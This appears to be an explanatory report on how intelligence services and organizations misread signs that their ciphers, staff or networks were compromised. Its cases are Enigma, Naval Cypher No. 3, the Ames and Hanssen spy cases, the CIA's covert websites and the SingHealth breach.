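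Three letters are too few in practice, because one supposition will often hold by chance at a wrong setting. A longer crib contains more of these loops, and the right setting has to satisfy all of them. The bombe followed such chains electrically and tested the possible plugboards together, so it did not have to search all 150 trillion of them separately. It only had to search the few million rotor settings, multiplied by the choices for the fourth rotor and reflector.

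Ostwald and Weierud (2016), in *History and Modern Cryptanalysis of Enigma's Pluggable Reflector*, used a computer to recover the key to a German air force message of March 1945. The machine that enciphered it had a reflector that operators could rewire, which brought the number of possible keys to about 3.3 × 10³⁴. They knew the plain text of 242 letters and found the key by working through about 212 million cases and then 78 more.

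German cryptographers also misjudged how easily an enemy could get cribs. Meyer writes that the armed services did not let the cipher offices monitor real German traffic, so the offices' security studies assumed that operators used the machine properly. The Poles had read German messages for years and knew much better how operators behaved. According to *German Naval Ciphers*, the navy's main blunders included constantly repeating stock phrases and sending the same text in two different ciphers. A codebreaker who read the easier version then had a crib for the harder one.

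The clerks who drew up the key lists reduced the 336 possible rotor arrangements by avoiding repetition, presumably to make the lists look well mixed. They never put the same rotor in the same position twice in a row, and they used every rotor once in the slowest position before using any there again. American codebreakers had noticed these patterns by November 1943, which halved their work.

### A keyword for a stolen key

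The navy's general regulations for Enigma, a 38-page pamphlet from 1941, required users to lock up the key lists, account for every copy and destroy them before they could be captured. The regulations made no allowance for codebreaking, either in setting out what the cipher's security depended on or in their emergency procedure.

The procedure used a secret keyword, or *Stichwort*, to alter the printed settings. In an example from a British history that Chris Intel Corner reproduces, every ship holds a sealed envelope marked PERSEUS. When a radio order arrives, the officers open the envelope and find the word DANZIG. They turn its letters into numbers, with A as 1 and Z as 26, and add these numbers to the day's key.

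| Part of the key | Printed setting | Change | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotors | 2, 7, 5 | Add 4 (D) to each, counting from 1 again after 8 | 6, 3, 1 |
| Rings | B, Y, L | Move on by 1, 14 and 26 (A, N and Z) | C, M, L |
| Plugboard | A–F, B–J, D–X and so on | Move every letter on by 9 (I) | J–O, K–S, M–G and so on |

An enemy who had the printed list but not the keyword would have had only 208 combinations to try. All three rotor numbers moved by the same amount, which left 8 possible rotor orders, and all the cables moved together, which left 26 sets of plugboard connections. Moving each rotor by a different amount would have multiplied the combinations by 42. For a completely unknown key, the British history gives 336 rotor orders and 140 million million plugboard settings, slightly below the exact number of settings. According to the history, the procedure had "some nuisance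 value" but was no substitute for a new key.

The navy responded to the message from Switzerland with a keyword, Andromeda. Such a keyword was not even a nuisance to codebreakers who worked out each day's key from a crib.

Later keywords used a number that the officers looked up in their navigational tables. The Americans learned this from a keyword called Bellatrix. When the German navy introduced the keyword Venus at the time of the Normandy landings, the Americans guessed that its number came from the same tables and broke the emergency key in less than an hour.

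### What the specialists worked out

German cryptographers attacked their own machine. *Information on the Enigma cipher machine found in the War Diary* (2017) prints the entries on Enigma from the diary of the army's cipher office, beginning in 1941. That spring, the office could recover the rotor settings from a message of about 60 letters if it already knew the plugboard. By July, it could recover the plugboard from about 200 letters if it already knew the rotor settings. In principle, it could have found both without knowing either in advance by trying the second method at every rotor setting, but it had no machine to do this.

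The work went slowly. One specialist fell behind on his report because he spent much of his time watching an English prisoner, and in August 1942 more urgent tasks interrupted the study of depths. In May 1943 the office noted that no single person knew everything its staff had learned about Enigma and that the existing reports were too confusing to consult easily, so it set out to write a summary. A year later it had finished the part on machines without a plugboard and had begun preparing the part on machines with one.

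In the summer of 1943 the office broke the commercial Enigma that Croatia was using, which had no plugboard, and read almost all the traffic. So the specialists knew that the rotors alone offered little protection. For the plugboard version, they estimated that operators would produce enough overlapping messages for an elementary solution less than 1 per cent of the time, provided that no more than 100,000 letters were sent on one key. They also thought that lining the messages up would take too much labour for any machine they had or were building. By their own account, they were still examining the important question of how far this view should change if the enemy had a considerable lead in deciphering machines.

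The Germans received two reports that might have helped with that question. An Allied prisoner in North Africa described a very large British and American "park" of punch-card machines. Meyer thinks this was a garbled reference to Bletchley Park, but nobody followed it up. Late in 1943, a German officer who had escaped in North Africa said that the Americans had a large deciphering organization with such machines, but the Germans could not confirm it.

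In March 1944 the army's specialists asked how a treacherous cipher clerk might betray the key. They found that he could do it by choosing the starting positions of five messages according to an agreed scheme. An enemy who knew the scheme could work out the day's settings, and German monitors would notice nothing even if they checked carefully. Presumably the scheme told the enemy what the enciphered letters at the head of each message stood for. If so, the clerk was supplying a small amount of known plaintext, or a crib. The specialists had shown how little known plaintext an enemy needed, but they imagined it coming from a traitor, although routine weather reports could also provide it.

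In May they went further, judging the navy's emergency key completely inadequate and its ordinary key probably solvable through its link with the call signs. They also found a general way to solve a plugboard Enigma from a message whose plain text was known, using a large auxiliary machine. The bombes had been doing this since 1940. On 25 August the armed forces' cipher office agreed that solving the army's Enigma was feasible with considerable machinery, but held that the navy's four-rotor version would still take too much equipment and time. American four-rotor bombes had by then been solving it regularly for almost a year.

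A young lieutenant, Hans-Joachim Frowein, gave the navy its own demonstration of Enigma's weakness. A prisoner told TICOM, the Allied mission that hunted for German codebreakers and their papers in 1945, that Frowein had taken part in a three- or four-month analysis that produced a theoretical solution. Chris Intel Corner dates the result to late 1944 and says he needed a crib, or piece of known or guessed plaintext, of 25 letters, while Meyer gives 50. A codebreaker could guess a crib of either length, since an opening such as "The weather in the Bay of Biscay will be" has 32 letters. Frowein received a decoration, and the navy ordered changes to the rotors too late to matter.

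Incompetence is therefore a poor explanation. Weierud and Zabell (2019) show in *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII* that some of Germany's best mathematicians worked on ciphers during the war, and they blame the way the cipher organizations used these mathematicians. In 1944, a lieutenant working for a few months produced a result that would have been far more useful in 1941.

### Improvements that came late

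The most promising improvement was a reflector that operators could rewire with plugs. Enigma's makers told the German military about it in August 1929, but Fenner and a colleague turned it down for legal reasons, apparently because their contract with the firm, and the secrecy that went with it, covered only the plugboard. The military changed its mind in 1940 and ordered more than 11,000 of the reflectors that year. The air force began using them on 1 January 1944.

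The new reflector could be wired in about 316 billion ways. An American army report written shortly after the war judged that if all users had adopted it, the Allies would have solved very few messages. Even those solutions would have stopped, because codebreakers needed solved messages to supply the next day's cribs. But the air force used the device only for its most sensitive messages and used the same key sheet for those as for the rest. Codebreakers could therefore find the day's rotors and plugboard from ordinary traffic and then had to recover only the reflector's wiring. The army thought the device too much trouble and eventually used it on a single key. The navy ordered about 4,100 but never put them into service.

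A second device, a rotor whose notches the user could change, made the rotors' motion less regular. A notch on each rotor determined when the next one stepped. On the naval machine the middle rotor moved every 13 or 26 letters, so a codebreaker could assume it had moved once or not at all during a short crib. The makers were ready to produce the new rotor in February 1943, but the army postponed a decision until it had trial results. Meyer adds that officials saw no hurry because they still considered Enigma secure. A Munich factory received an order for 8,000 in July 1944, later raised to 12,000, and had nearly finished them when the war ended.

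The air force also introduced the Uhr, a dial with 40 positions that altered the plugboard connections. Thimbleby notes that operators sometimes sent the same message with and without it, which gave the codebreakers a crib. He argues that the Germans kept adding complexity without questioning the basic design. That criticism applies to the Uhr, and even more to the keyword procedure, but the rewirable reflector was a serious obstacle and failed because of how people used it.

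Sources disagree about how much a simpler change, to the plugboard's wiring, would have helped. On the ordinary plugboard, a cable that changed W to A also changed A to W. *German Naval Ciphers* calls the failure to remove this symmetry the navy's most glaring neglect, since separate single leads would have been just as easy to make. Gordon Welchman, who had helped design the bombe, thought single leads would almost have stopped the codebreaking. Thimbleby replies that Enigma as a whole would have remained symmetrical, so no such rewiring could have had that effect. Welchman's view seems stronger. When codebreakers supposed that W went to A, they could also infer that A went to W, and follow a new chain from every A in the crib. Single leads would have removed those extra deductions, even though the machine would still have deciphered with the same settings it used to encipher.

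The Germans could also have made Enigma more secure without new equipment. In November 1942, after the British captured army Enigma keys in North Africa, the Germans stopped sending some of the routine messages that had served as cribs. Meyer reports that this set British codebreakers back for some time.

### Blind, or suspicious of the wrong thing?

Historians disagree about how much the Germans suspected. Ratcliff (2003), in *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure*, attributes their confidence to Enigma's large number of possible keys and to their neglect of "the practical mathematics of cipher machines". In her view, they did not realize Enigma had been compromised.

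Meyer thinks that Allied interrogators relied too heavily on what senior German cryptographers told them in 1945. These men insisted that Enigma was unbreakable, and they had a reason to, because they used the same argument to excuse their failure against Typex, the comparable British machine. Captured documents and testimony from more junior witnesses showed less confidence. Meyer argues that from 1943 the Germans acted as if they knew that a large mechanized effort was under way against Enigma, while suspecting that traitors were giving away the keys.

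There is a good deal of evidence that the Germans were uneasy about Enigma. Late in 1942 the air force's chief signal officer rated it as only partly secure and banned sending operational orders by radio. Air force listening posts in Italy replaced the numbers of Allied units with code words, in case the enemy was deciphering their reports. The navy conceded that the enemy had almost certainly read U-boat ciphers for a short period in 1943, but held that this was possible only if someone had captured or betrayed both the keyword and all the cipher material. In late 1944 General Gimmler, who coordinated cipher security for the armed forces, lectured on the Americans' use of "most modern mechanical devices" in codebreaking.

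Precautions like these don't show what the people who took them believed. A careful staff keeps its most important orders off the radio however good its ciphers are, because any key list can be stolen. Meyer also writes that the Germans strongly suspected one or more clerks of choosing settings to help the enemy, but the diary entry records only that the army studied how such a betrayal could work.

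He also compares Enigma with the cipher teleprinters, which carried high-level messages. The Allies called two of these machines Tunny and Sturgeon, and Sturgeon was much harder to break. But after the Allies captured a Sturgeon machine in North Africa, the Germans forbade its use for secret information and warned that the enemy might decipher it. They continued to trust Tunny, although the British were reading great numbers of its messages. The Allies did not capture a Tunny machine until the war in Europe was over. German experts had found weaknesses in Tunny too. In 1937, two of them discovered that they could solve a message from an early version within two days. Officials apparently worried when they learned that the enemy had a machine or had once read its messages, but gave much less weight to the weaknesses their own analysts found.

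This fits Meyer's claim that they suspected betrayal better than his suggestion that they may have known about the codebreaking. If they had known, the obvious response would have been to issue the rewirable reflectors they had already ordered and use them for every message, with fresh key sheets. German forces had more than 30,000 Enigmas, so cost and disruption explain some of the delay, but they don't explain why the air force used the new reflector for so few messages once it had it. Meyer concedes that the Germans apparently never discovered the codebreaking, since they never made the simple changes that would have shut the Allies out.

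Ratcliff's reading fits the naval staff well but the army's specialists less well. By the summer of 1944 the specialists knew that an enemy with enough machinery could solve the army's Enigma without a traitor or a stolen key. The diary entries contain no sign that they asked whether anyone was already doing it.

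## Did other military and intelligence services judge their losses better?

The British and Americans also had a compromised cipher, Naval Cypher No. 3, which their navies shared for running Atlantic convoys. German codebreakers read much of it from early 1942 until June 1943, and at their best they read about 80 per cent of the messages they intercepted. Nearly every day from February 1943, they also read the signal in which the Admiralty, the British navy's headquarters, listed suspected U-boat positions. Dönitz was searching such reports for signs that Enigma was broken, and the Allies were reading it at the time.

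The Admiralty's *Review of the Security of Naval Codes and Cyphers* (1945) draws on captured German papers and interrogations of German codebreakers, so it allows a rare comparison between what a service believed about its ciphers and what the enemy was reading at the time.

### A cipher its owners already doubted

No. 3 was a codebook in which a clerk looked up each word or phrase and wrote down its four-digit group. An enemy with enough messages could gradually rebuild such a book, so the clerk disguised each group by subtraction, using the next group from a printed table of 15,000.

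Suppose the codebook group for a word is 4417 and the table group is 2953. The clerk subtracts the second from the first digit by digit, without borrowing, and sends 2564. Another clerk starts a message at the same place in the table, where his codebook group is 7026, and sends 5173. A codebreaker who subtracts 2564 from 5173 in the same way gets 3619, which is also the difference between 7026 and 4417 because the table group cancels out. He has learned something about the codebook without knowing the table. The more messages clerks enciphered with a table, the more often two messages used the same part of it.

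When No. 3 came into use in June 1941, experts in both countries overestimated the security of this kind of system, though they were less confident than the German naval staff. Standing instructions described the best British codes and ciphers as unbreakable if users followed a few simple rules, but in 1941 the Admiralty told the fleet that this was no longer entirely true because wartime traffic had grown too much.

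The Admiralty had identified the right danger, and it spent the next two years trying to reduce it. It added a second table for the North Atlantic in April 1942, but had no further edition ready, so the first edition stayed in use for three months. By September it was replacing the tables every fifteen days, and by the following February every ten. One precaution, introduced in August 1942, backfired. To protect the predictable wording of addresses, clerks began enciphering the address of a message from the left-hand pages of the table and the text from the right-hand pages. The German codebreakers hardly noticed the change, but it nearly halved the number of groups available for the text, and the overlaps reached their highest level yet.

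New tables were also of limited use while the codebook stayed the same. By April 1943 the Admiralty assumed that the Germans had recovered many of the codebook's groups, and it had long known that a new edition was overdue. But it had no edition to spare. Setting one aside for the Americans in 1941 had already forced the British to keep their own books in service longer than intended. In May 1943 the Admiralty asked the US Navy Department to let American escorts use the standard British cipher instead, but the Americans refused. A new book replaced No. 3 on 10 June.

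The Admiralty suspected its cipher but kept using it because it had no replacement. This was not explaining away, since the Admiralty had not attributed the evidence to an innocent cause. It did underestimate the problem. While it worried about the Germans recovering code groups, they were sometimes learning of convoy movements ten to twenty hours in advance.

An earlier decision shows how hard it was to judge a precaution without seeing its effect on the enemy. Each message carried an indicator, a group that told the recipient where in the table to begin. Codebreakers could use plain indicators to find overlapping messages. In January 1941 the Admiralty began disguising the indicators in its main ciphers. For about four weeks the Germans could read nothing in the main naval cipher, and for some time afterwards they read barely a tenth of their former volume. In September the Admiralty went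 back to plain indicators, a step it regretted once it had the German records. It did not disguise the indicators of No. 3 until 15 December 1942.

### Proof from the enemy's orders

The Allies proved the leak by reading Enigma traffic. German headquarters radioed useful information from Allied convoy messages to the senior officers of U-boat packs, and Allied codebreakers reading those orders could compare what the Germans knew with what the convoy cipher had carried. A close match was the kind of proof Maertens had lacked in 1941.

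The Allies lost this independent channel for most of 1942, after the Atlantic U-boats changed to the four-rotor Enigma, and in those months the Germans had their greatest success against No. 3. The Allies regained the channel in December, two days before the disguised indicators came in. The timing was probably a coincidence, since ships all over the Atlantic must have received the new procedure well beforehand. Nearly six more months passed before the book changed, and the Admiralty had already planned a new book for British ships that June, so the decrypts may have done more to settle the argument than to determine when the change happened.

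The Allies reasoned better in some ways. They measured how heavily they were using each cipher table and treated codebreaking as an ordinary danger, while the German navy's regulations for Enigma made no allowance for it. But they could not tell from these practices how much the Germans were reading, and needed to see German orders to find out.

The Germans had a channel of the same kind in the Allied position reports, but it gave them weaker evidence because the British protected their source with cover stories. The independent channel explains most of the difference between the two navies, but it worked as well as it did for the British partly because the Germans were less careful about what they put in their orders.

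The same review describes a minor case in which German codebreakers wrongly blamed a traitor. In December 1943 they suddenly became unable to read the traffic of Britain's auxiliary vessels. They first supposed that the British had replaced a codebook after only nine months, and the only reason they could think of was treachery by Pietro Badoglio, the Italian prime minister, whose government had changed sides that autumn. They were skilled enough to work out within weeks that the British had introduced a new system of tables, but they blamed the Italians for that too. The change was actually part of a planned series of British improvements.

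### Aldrich Ames

The CIA's slowness in catching Aldrich Ames suggests that organizations do not always blame traitors first. Ames headed the CIA branch that examined its Soviet operations for signs of compromise. On 13 June 1985 he gave a Soviet embassy official between five and seven pounds of documents, which identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began arresting these sources within months, but the FBI did not arrest Ames until February 1994.

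*An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, describes how the CIA explained its losses in the intervening years. The agency first suspected Edward Lee Howard, whom it had trained for a post in Moscow and then dismissed in 1983. A KGB defector's information exposed him in August 1985, and he fled the country the next month. Howard was a convincing explanation because he had in fact betrayed operations, and he no longer worked for the agency.

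But Howard could not have caused all the losses. By the end of 1985, the division that ran Soviet operations knew that important agents he had never heard of were under arrest. A later count found that, of 16 recruited agents lost in 1985 and 1986, Howard had certainly known about three, might have known something about seven more, and could not have betrayed the other six.

CIA officers next suspected that the KGB had got into the agency's communications with its posts abroad. Late in 1985 they ran a series of probes to test this, but detected no reaction from the KGB. The result was not conclusive, because the KGB might have ignored the probes to protect a good source. Still, the CIA had tried early on to catch the enemy exploiting the suspected channel, which the German naval staff failed to do in four years of inquiries.

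At about the same time, CIA director William Casey had a senior official review the losses. The official concluded, in nine or ten pages, that problems visible in each case could explain its failure. The naval staff had treated its four cases the same way in October 1941. Almost any single arrest can be blamed on a careless meeting or a nervous agent. Separate mistakes cannot easily explain why so many agents were caught within a few months, but the CIA never entirely dropped that explanation.

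Professional experience also misled counterintelligence officers. They believed that if the KGB had recruited someone inside the CIA, it would not arrest everyone he named, because that would draw attention to him. KGB officers understood this danger and told Ames they regretted the arrests, but they thought the political leadership felt it had little choice. The counterintelligence officers had assumed that their adversary was free to choose the cleverest course, as Maertens did when he believed that an enemy who had read the Tarrafal Bay message would have sent a better ambush.

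From early 1986 the division allowed very few people to know about new Soviet cases, and the new agents seemed to survive. Some officers later concluded that whatever had caused the losses was over. But the new agents would also be expected to survive if the leak were a person who no longer had access to such cases.

In October 1986 the CIA appointed a small task force to search for the cause of the losses. It had four members, two of them retired officers brought back for the work. They looked for features the lost cases had in common and asked which employees had known about them. But they drew up no formal list of suspects, investigated no individual, and did not thoroughly compare the lost cases with those that had survived. Then a Marine guard, Clayton Lonetree, confessed to a relationship with the KGB, and another guard said that Lonetree had let Soviet officers into the Moscow embassy.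 The task force spent months on the possibility that these officers had read the CIA's files there. The second guard withdrew his statement, and by August 1987 most of the team had given up the theory. Ames, by then in Rome, wrote to the KGB that the Lonetree case would divert attention from him.

The KGB encouraged the CIA to explain away its losses. It spread word among its own officers that Howard was mainly to blame, and used agents it had already arrested to make it seem that they were still safe. In June 1988 a KGB officer told the CIA that five lost cases had failed because of poor tradecraft (the methods spies use to avoid discovery). CIA officers disagreed about whether to believe him and spent two years analysing what he had said. They had recognized in late 1986 that such stories might form a pattern, but this did not bring them closer to asking whom the KGB was protecting.

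By 1988 a single investigator was handling both the losses and another possible penetration of the agency. For about a year he also investigated an employee who was spending far more than his salary. The employee proved that the money came from his spouse's inheritance. The agency removed him from sensitive operations even though he was innocent. Ames told colleagues a similar story, that his wife's family in Colombia was rich, and nobody checked it properly while he was in Rome. He later returned to headquarters and the Soviet division.

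The CIA did consider that it might have a traitor, but pursued the possibility weakly and late. A presidential advisory board had identified the reason in 1986, when its review of the Howard case found a "fundamental inability" in the Soviet division to imagine that an officer of the CIA's clandestine service could be a spy. Casey sent a furious memorandum about this attitude, but the Senate committee found little sign that it affected the search for the cause of the losses.

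A joint CIA and FBI unit formed in 1991 eventually obtained compelling evidence against Ames, but its March 1993 report presented him only as one of 40 CIA employees with access to the lost operations, according to *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. His guilty plea and the searches after his arrest removed any remaining doubt about what he had done.

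### Robert Hanssen and the wrong man

The FBI was more willing to believe there were traitors, but only outside the FBI. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who specialized in Soviet counterintelligence, spied for Moscow in three periods between 1979 and 2001. In October 1985 he named the FBI's two most valuable Soviet sources, the KGB officers Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, confirming information Ames had already given.

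When the FBI learned late in 1986 that both men were under arrest, it set up a six-person task force to find out whether one of its own employees was responsible. The bureau's records were too poor to show who had had access to the two cases, so the team investigated nobody. In September 1987 it reported no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI, although it had not established how the KGB had found the men. With such poor records, the lack of evidence gave little reason to believe that the staff were loyal.

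Another study examined more than 50 FBI operations that had gone wrong since 1986. Its November 1988 report suggested that a spy in the CIA was the more likely cause, but Hanssen had betrayed most of the important operations. A third team set out to resolve old allegations about spies in the FBI, starting with the earliest. It concluded that there had been two such spies before 1964, but the bureau abandoned the project in 1989, before the team had reached the 1980s.

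After Ames's arrest, the FBI looked for another spy, reportedly a more damaging one. It decided early that he worked for the CIA and settled on a particular officer. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General considers the initial choice understandable given the information available. But the investigators grew more certain that the officer was the spy even though an extensive investigation produced no conclusive evidence of espionage. This was partly because he sometimes behaved in ways they found suspicious, and partly because they believed an objective, scientific process had identified him. Although they had information suggesting that the spy might be an FBI employee, they never opened even a preliminary inquiry into one.

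Several senior managers had serious doubts but did not insist on a fresh look. The bureau asked the Justice Department whether prosecutors could charge the officer. Its 70-page report to the department presented his guilt as certain and left out important weaknesses in the evidence. Managers who expected the department to decline the case were relying on lawyers who lacked information the managers had.

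In late 2000 the FBI received information that identified Hanssen. It brought him back to headquarters, where it could watch him, and on 12 February 2001 it found $50,000 that the Russians had left for him at a hiding place. Agents arrested him six days later, after he left a package at another hiding place. The bureau later cleared the CIA officer it had suspected. Nothing in its investigation of him had led it to drop him as a suspect.

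Besides harming the CIA officer it wrongly accused, the investigation took up effort that might have gone into other suspects and helped bring the real spy, Hanssen, back to espionage. He had been inactive since 1991, apart from one failed approach to Russian military intelligence. In the spring of 1999, while searching the FBI's computer system, he came across documents from the investigation that staff had put there by mistake. Within a day he had the suspect's name. He decided to warn the Russians and thereby "save" the CIA officer, and he also needed money. He resumed spying that summer and gave away two FBI sources in the Russian services. Hanssen's claim that he wanted to save an innocent man deserves some suspicion, but discovering the investigation plainly mattered to him.

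Fear of accusing innocent people can also protect a spy. After 1994, managers in the FBI's national security division proposed random polygraph tests for staff, but the bureau's leaders refused, largely because they worried about false positives. The worry was reasonable, and polygraphs also miss guilty people. Ames passed one in 1986, a year after he began spying. Reviewing records of staff computer searches would have been less intrusive. Hanssen repeatedly searched the FBI's computer system for his own name, his address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. The system could record such searches, but the bureau rarely reviewed the records unless someone had already made an allegation.

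### The CIA's secret websites

In the Ames and Hanssen cases, the agencies were looking for a traitor, and there was one. The CIA's losses in China and Iran around 2010 were harder to interpret because the agency had both a suspected traitor and a compromised communications system.

The system was a set of websites, most of them simple pages about news or hobbies, with a hidden way for informants to contact the CIA. The CIA had used it in the Middle East before bringing it to China. In *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (Foreign Policy, 2018), officials say that Chinese security officers then began arresting the right people very quickly. Business Insider, relaying the same reporting, says people in the agency assumed that nobody could breach the system and that it made the CIA "invincible".

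John Reidy, a CIA contractor, recognized a critical weakness in the system years before the losses and reported it, according to the National Security Archive (2018), which summarizes press reports and papers from his case. The agency did not act on his report. He lost his job in 2011 after arranging to testify to the House of Representatives intelligence committee, and in 2014 he appealed against the CIA's handling of his case. This sequence does not prove that he lost his job because of the warning, but it does show that the CIA had reason to suspect the system before its informants died.

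The number of dead is uncertain. DW's *China 'killed CIA sources, crippled spying'* (2017), summarizing New York Times reporting, reports that as many as 20 people were killed or imprisoned between 2010 and 2012. Former officials told Foreign Policy that China had executed about 30 informants and people close to them.

The FBI began an intense investigation in about 2012 that led to the arrest of Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer, in 2018. Officials still disagreed about what had happened. Goldman reported in *Ex-CIA Officer Suspected of Compromising Chinese Informants is Arrested* that some believed Lee had betrayed the network, while others believed the Chinese had broken into the communications system. A third group thought both had happened, and that careless work by CIA officers in China had made things worse.

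One official blamed the communications system on the grounds that "you could tell the Chinese weren't guessing". That is weak evidence, because a well-placed traitor also leads to accurate arrests, as happened with the KGB in 1985. A better test is whether China caught informants whom Lee could not have known about, since the same kind of test cleared Howard of some of the earlier losses. Public accounts don't settle whether China did. The losses in Iran are more useful evidence, because the same system was in use there and Iran seems to have broken it at around the same time. Betrayal by an officer who knew the Chinese network would not obviously explain the losses in both countries.

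Outsiders later examined the system. Reuters journalists found one of the old websites in an internet archive after speaking to a former informant who had used it. Citizen Lab's *Statement on the fatal flaws* (2022) reports that University of Toronto researchers started from a single site and used publicly available material to identify 885 that they were confident the CIA had used. An intelligence service that found one site could have looked for the others in a similar way. According to Reuters' *How Iranian Informants Were Failed by the CIA*, the analysis suggests that the system may have exposed at least 20 other informants in Iran and possibly hundreds elsewhere. The article dates the system's closure to 2013.

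This settles whether the system was safe. It does not establish which arrests followed from its failure and which, if any, from a betrayal.

### Blaming traitors, or sparing what is trusted?

The four cases give little support to the idea that organizations blame traitors first.

| Case | What the organization trusted | What it blamed | What settled the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Cypher No. 3 | The cipher's tables, with growing doubts | Overuse of the tables | German orders that the Allies had deciphered |
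| Ames | Its serving operations officers | A dismissed trainee, communications, embassy guards, mistakes in each case | A joint CIA and FBI investigation, then a guilty plea |
| Hanssen | FBI employees | A CIA officer | Information the FBI received in late 2000, then surveillance |
| CIA websites | The communications system | A traitor, the system, careless officers, or a combination | Outside research showed the system was unsafe; the cause of each loss remains disputed |

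Organizations tend not to investigate what they trust most. The German navy trusted its cipher machine, so it looked for traitors and enemy sensors instead. In 1985 the CIA trusted its officers and tested its communications. The FBI searched hard for a traitor but missed the one it employed because it trusted its own staff.

The rule is easy to abuse, however. Anyone who knows how an inquiry ended can claim that it must have trusted whatever it overlooked, and then no case could count against the rule. Applying it therefore requires separate evidence of trust. That evidence is good for the FBI, which in 25 years never asked Hanssen to take a polygraph test or disclose his finances, and reinvestigated his background once. For the CIA's operations officers, the evidence is the advisory board's criticism over Howard, made years before anyone had identified Ames. The evidence about the websites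 is weaker, because the remark about feeling invincible comes from officials looking back on a disaster. The FBI also had a real suspect in Lee, so its investigation of him does not show that anyone was shielding the system.

A service that has lost faith in a system may still depend on it, which helps the enemy about as much as misplaced trust would. The Admiralty suspected for many months that Naval Cypher No. 3 was compromised, but it went on sending convoy messages in it because the ships that would have needed a new book were spread across thousands of miles of ocean and the printers could not keep up.

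## How have modern organizations dismissed signs of state hacking?

Servers log who signed in, from which machine and what they requested, so evidence of espionage often exists while the theft is still going on. But the same logs also record many forgotten passwords, software faults and unusual but legitimate actions by staff. The people who first notice a real intrusion are often technicians who can't be sure what they have found and have little authority to act on it.

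In June 2018, administrators in Singapore noticed attempts to break into a database of patient records sixteen days before the intruders began copying it. A warning reached the two people responsible for acting on it, but senior management heard nothing until the theft was over.

### SingHealth: what the administrators saw

The database belonged to SingHealth, a group of public hospitals and clinics. A separate company, Integrated Health Information Systems (IHiS), ran it and handled security incidents. The government later set up a Committee of Inquiry, which heard 37 witnesses, according to MDDI's *Government's response to the report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019), a ministerial speech to parliament. (MDDI is Singapore's digital ministry, and COI stands for Committee of Inquiry.)

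*Singapore Population-scale Data Breach* (2019) reproduces the executive summary of the committee's public report. The intruders got in around 23 August 2017, probably by phishing (tricking staff with deceptive messages). They lay low for several months, then spread through the network and took over many accounts, including administrators'. By May 2018 they had reached the Citrix servers at Singapore General Hospital, which stood between the staff's workstations and the database. From there they tried and failed to log in to the database.

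Administrators first noticed the intrusion on 11 June, when they saw unauthorized logins to the Citrix servers and failed attempts to access the database. They saw similar activity on 12, 13 and 26 June, but did not notice that the intruders obtained a working database login on 26 June. The intruders began copying data the next day, and nobody noticed for a week. On 4 July an administrator spotted strange queries running on the database and worked with colleagues to stop them and block any more.

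By then the intruders had the names, addresses, identity numbers and dates of birth of almost 1.5 million patients. They also had the outpatient medication records of about 159,000 of these patients. They had repeatedly looked up the prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong. The government says it knows who the intruders were but has not named them. The committee found that they had the characteristics of a type of group that usually works for a state.

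### SingHealth: waiting for proof

Ernest Tan managed security incident response at IHiS. Wee Jia Huo, SingHealth's information security officer, was responsible for deciding whether to alert senior management, as Tham (2019) explains in *Probe report on SingHealth data breach points to basic failings*. Both belonged to an internal chat group where Benjamin Lee, of IHiS's computer emergency response team, warned of suspicious network activity on 13 June.

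When Tan returned from leave on 18 June, he was "not concerned" and chose to wait for forensic analysis, according to *SingHealth cyber attack COI* (Daud, 2018), a report on the hearings. Wee didn't raise the alarm either.

Tan believed that the company's procedure covered only successful attacks. *security incident involved in singhealth data breach never reported*, a notice from the privacy association IAPP, quotes him as saying that staff could report only "an actual breach" or a successful compromise of critical infrastructure. Failed attempts on the database did not qualify. But the intruders had already logged in to the Citrix servers without authorization and were failing only at the last step.

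Waiting for proof was harder to defend because nobody was looking for it urgently. Tan told the inquiry that nobody had investigated where the workstations behind the suspicious activity were, or whether they were infected. Waiting also meant reporting too late, because the clearest proof that someone had broken into the database would be seeing them use it. The committee recommended that response plans state plainly that even an attempt to compromise a system is reportable.

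Tan also admitted thinking, "If I report the matter, what do I get?" His answer was that more people would chase him for updates. On 4 July Lee told the group that they really needed to escalate because the attacker was already in the network. On 6 July, the day his mother went into hospital, Tan replied, "Once we escalate to management, there will be no day, no night."

That reply is damning, but the delay around it led to no theft of patient records, because the administrators had shut the intruders out of the database on 4 July. The delay was still dangerous, since the intruders had another foothold in the network and used it on 19 July. The more harmful delay ran from 18 June, when Tan returned, to 26 June, when the intruders obtained the login. By his own account, Tan was not worried during those eight days, so his idea of what counted as an incident probably mattered more than his dread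 of extra work.

The committee also thought staff may have been reluctant to report because a false alarm would make them look bad. It was more cautious about this motive than about the fear of extra pressure, which Tan had admitted.

Wee did not understand the information he received and did not try to. The committee found "an alarming lack of concern" on his part, even after it was clear that someone had potentially breached a critical system. He left the decision to Tan, who, according to Daud, did not think it was his responsibility to raise the alarm.

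The company's administrators had no framework for reporting incidents, and SingHealth's chief information officer told the inquiry that there was no written protocol for reporting cyber attacks. He said staff should have gone straight to higher management, even with vague evidence, because speed mattered more than the chain of command. This advice was sensible, but it would have helped more if staff had read it in a written protocol before June.

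The committee thought the intruders could have been stopped if staff had recognized the attack and acted. An earlier report would probably have saved the records, but this is not certain. The intruders could still run commands in the network nine days after Singapore's Cyber Security Agency joined the investigation on 10 July. On 20 July SingHealth cut its staff's computers off from the internet, and the suspicious activity ended. A report on 18 June would have left nine days before the copying started, enough time to watch the database closely, even if not to clear the whole network.

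IHiS had also been warned earlier about weaknesses in its systems. The Online Citizen (2018) reports that a simulated attack in March 2017 found high-risk weaknesses in a cloud system used to reach patients' records. Executives heard about them more than a year before the inquiry, but the company mismanaged the repairs, and some weaknesses remained when the intruders broke in.

In 2014, an IHiS employee, Zhao Hainan, emailed a rival of the company that supplied the records software about an alleged flaw in it, and IHiS dismissed him. Lim (2018) reports in *SingHealth COI hearing* that the chief executive at the time called the email "clearly reprehensible behaviour" but did not find out from Zhao what the flaw was. IHiS could have asked him about it and still dismissed him for misconduct. The committee concluded that the intruders had probably used a coding flaw in the same software to get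 their login, though it may not have been the flaw Zhao had found.

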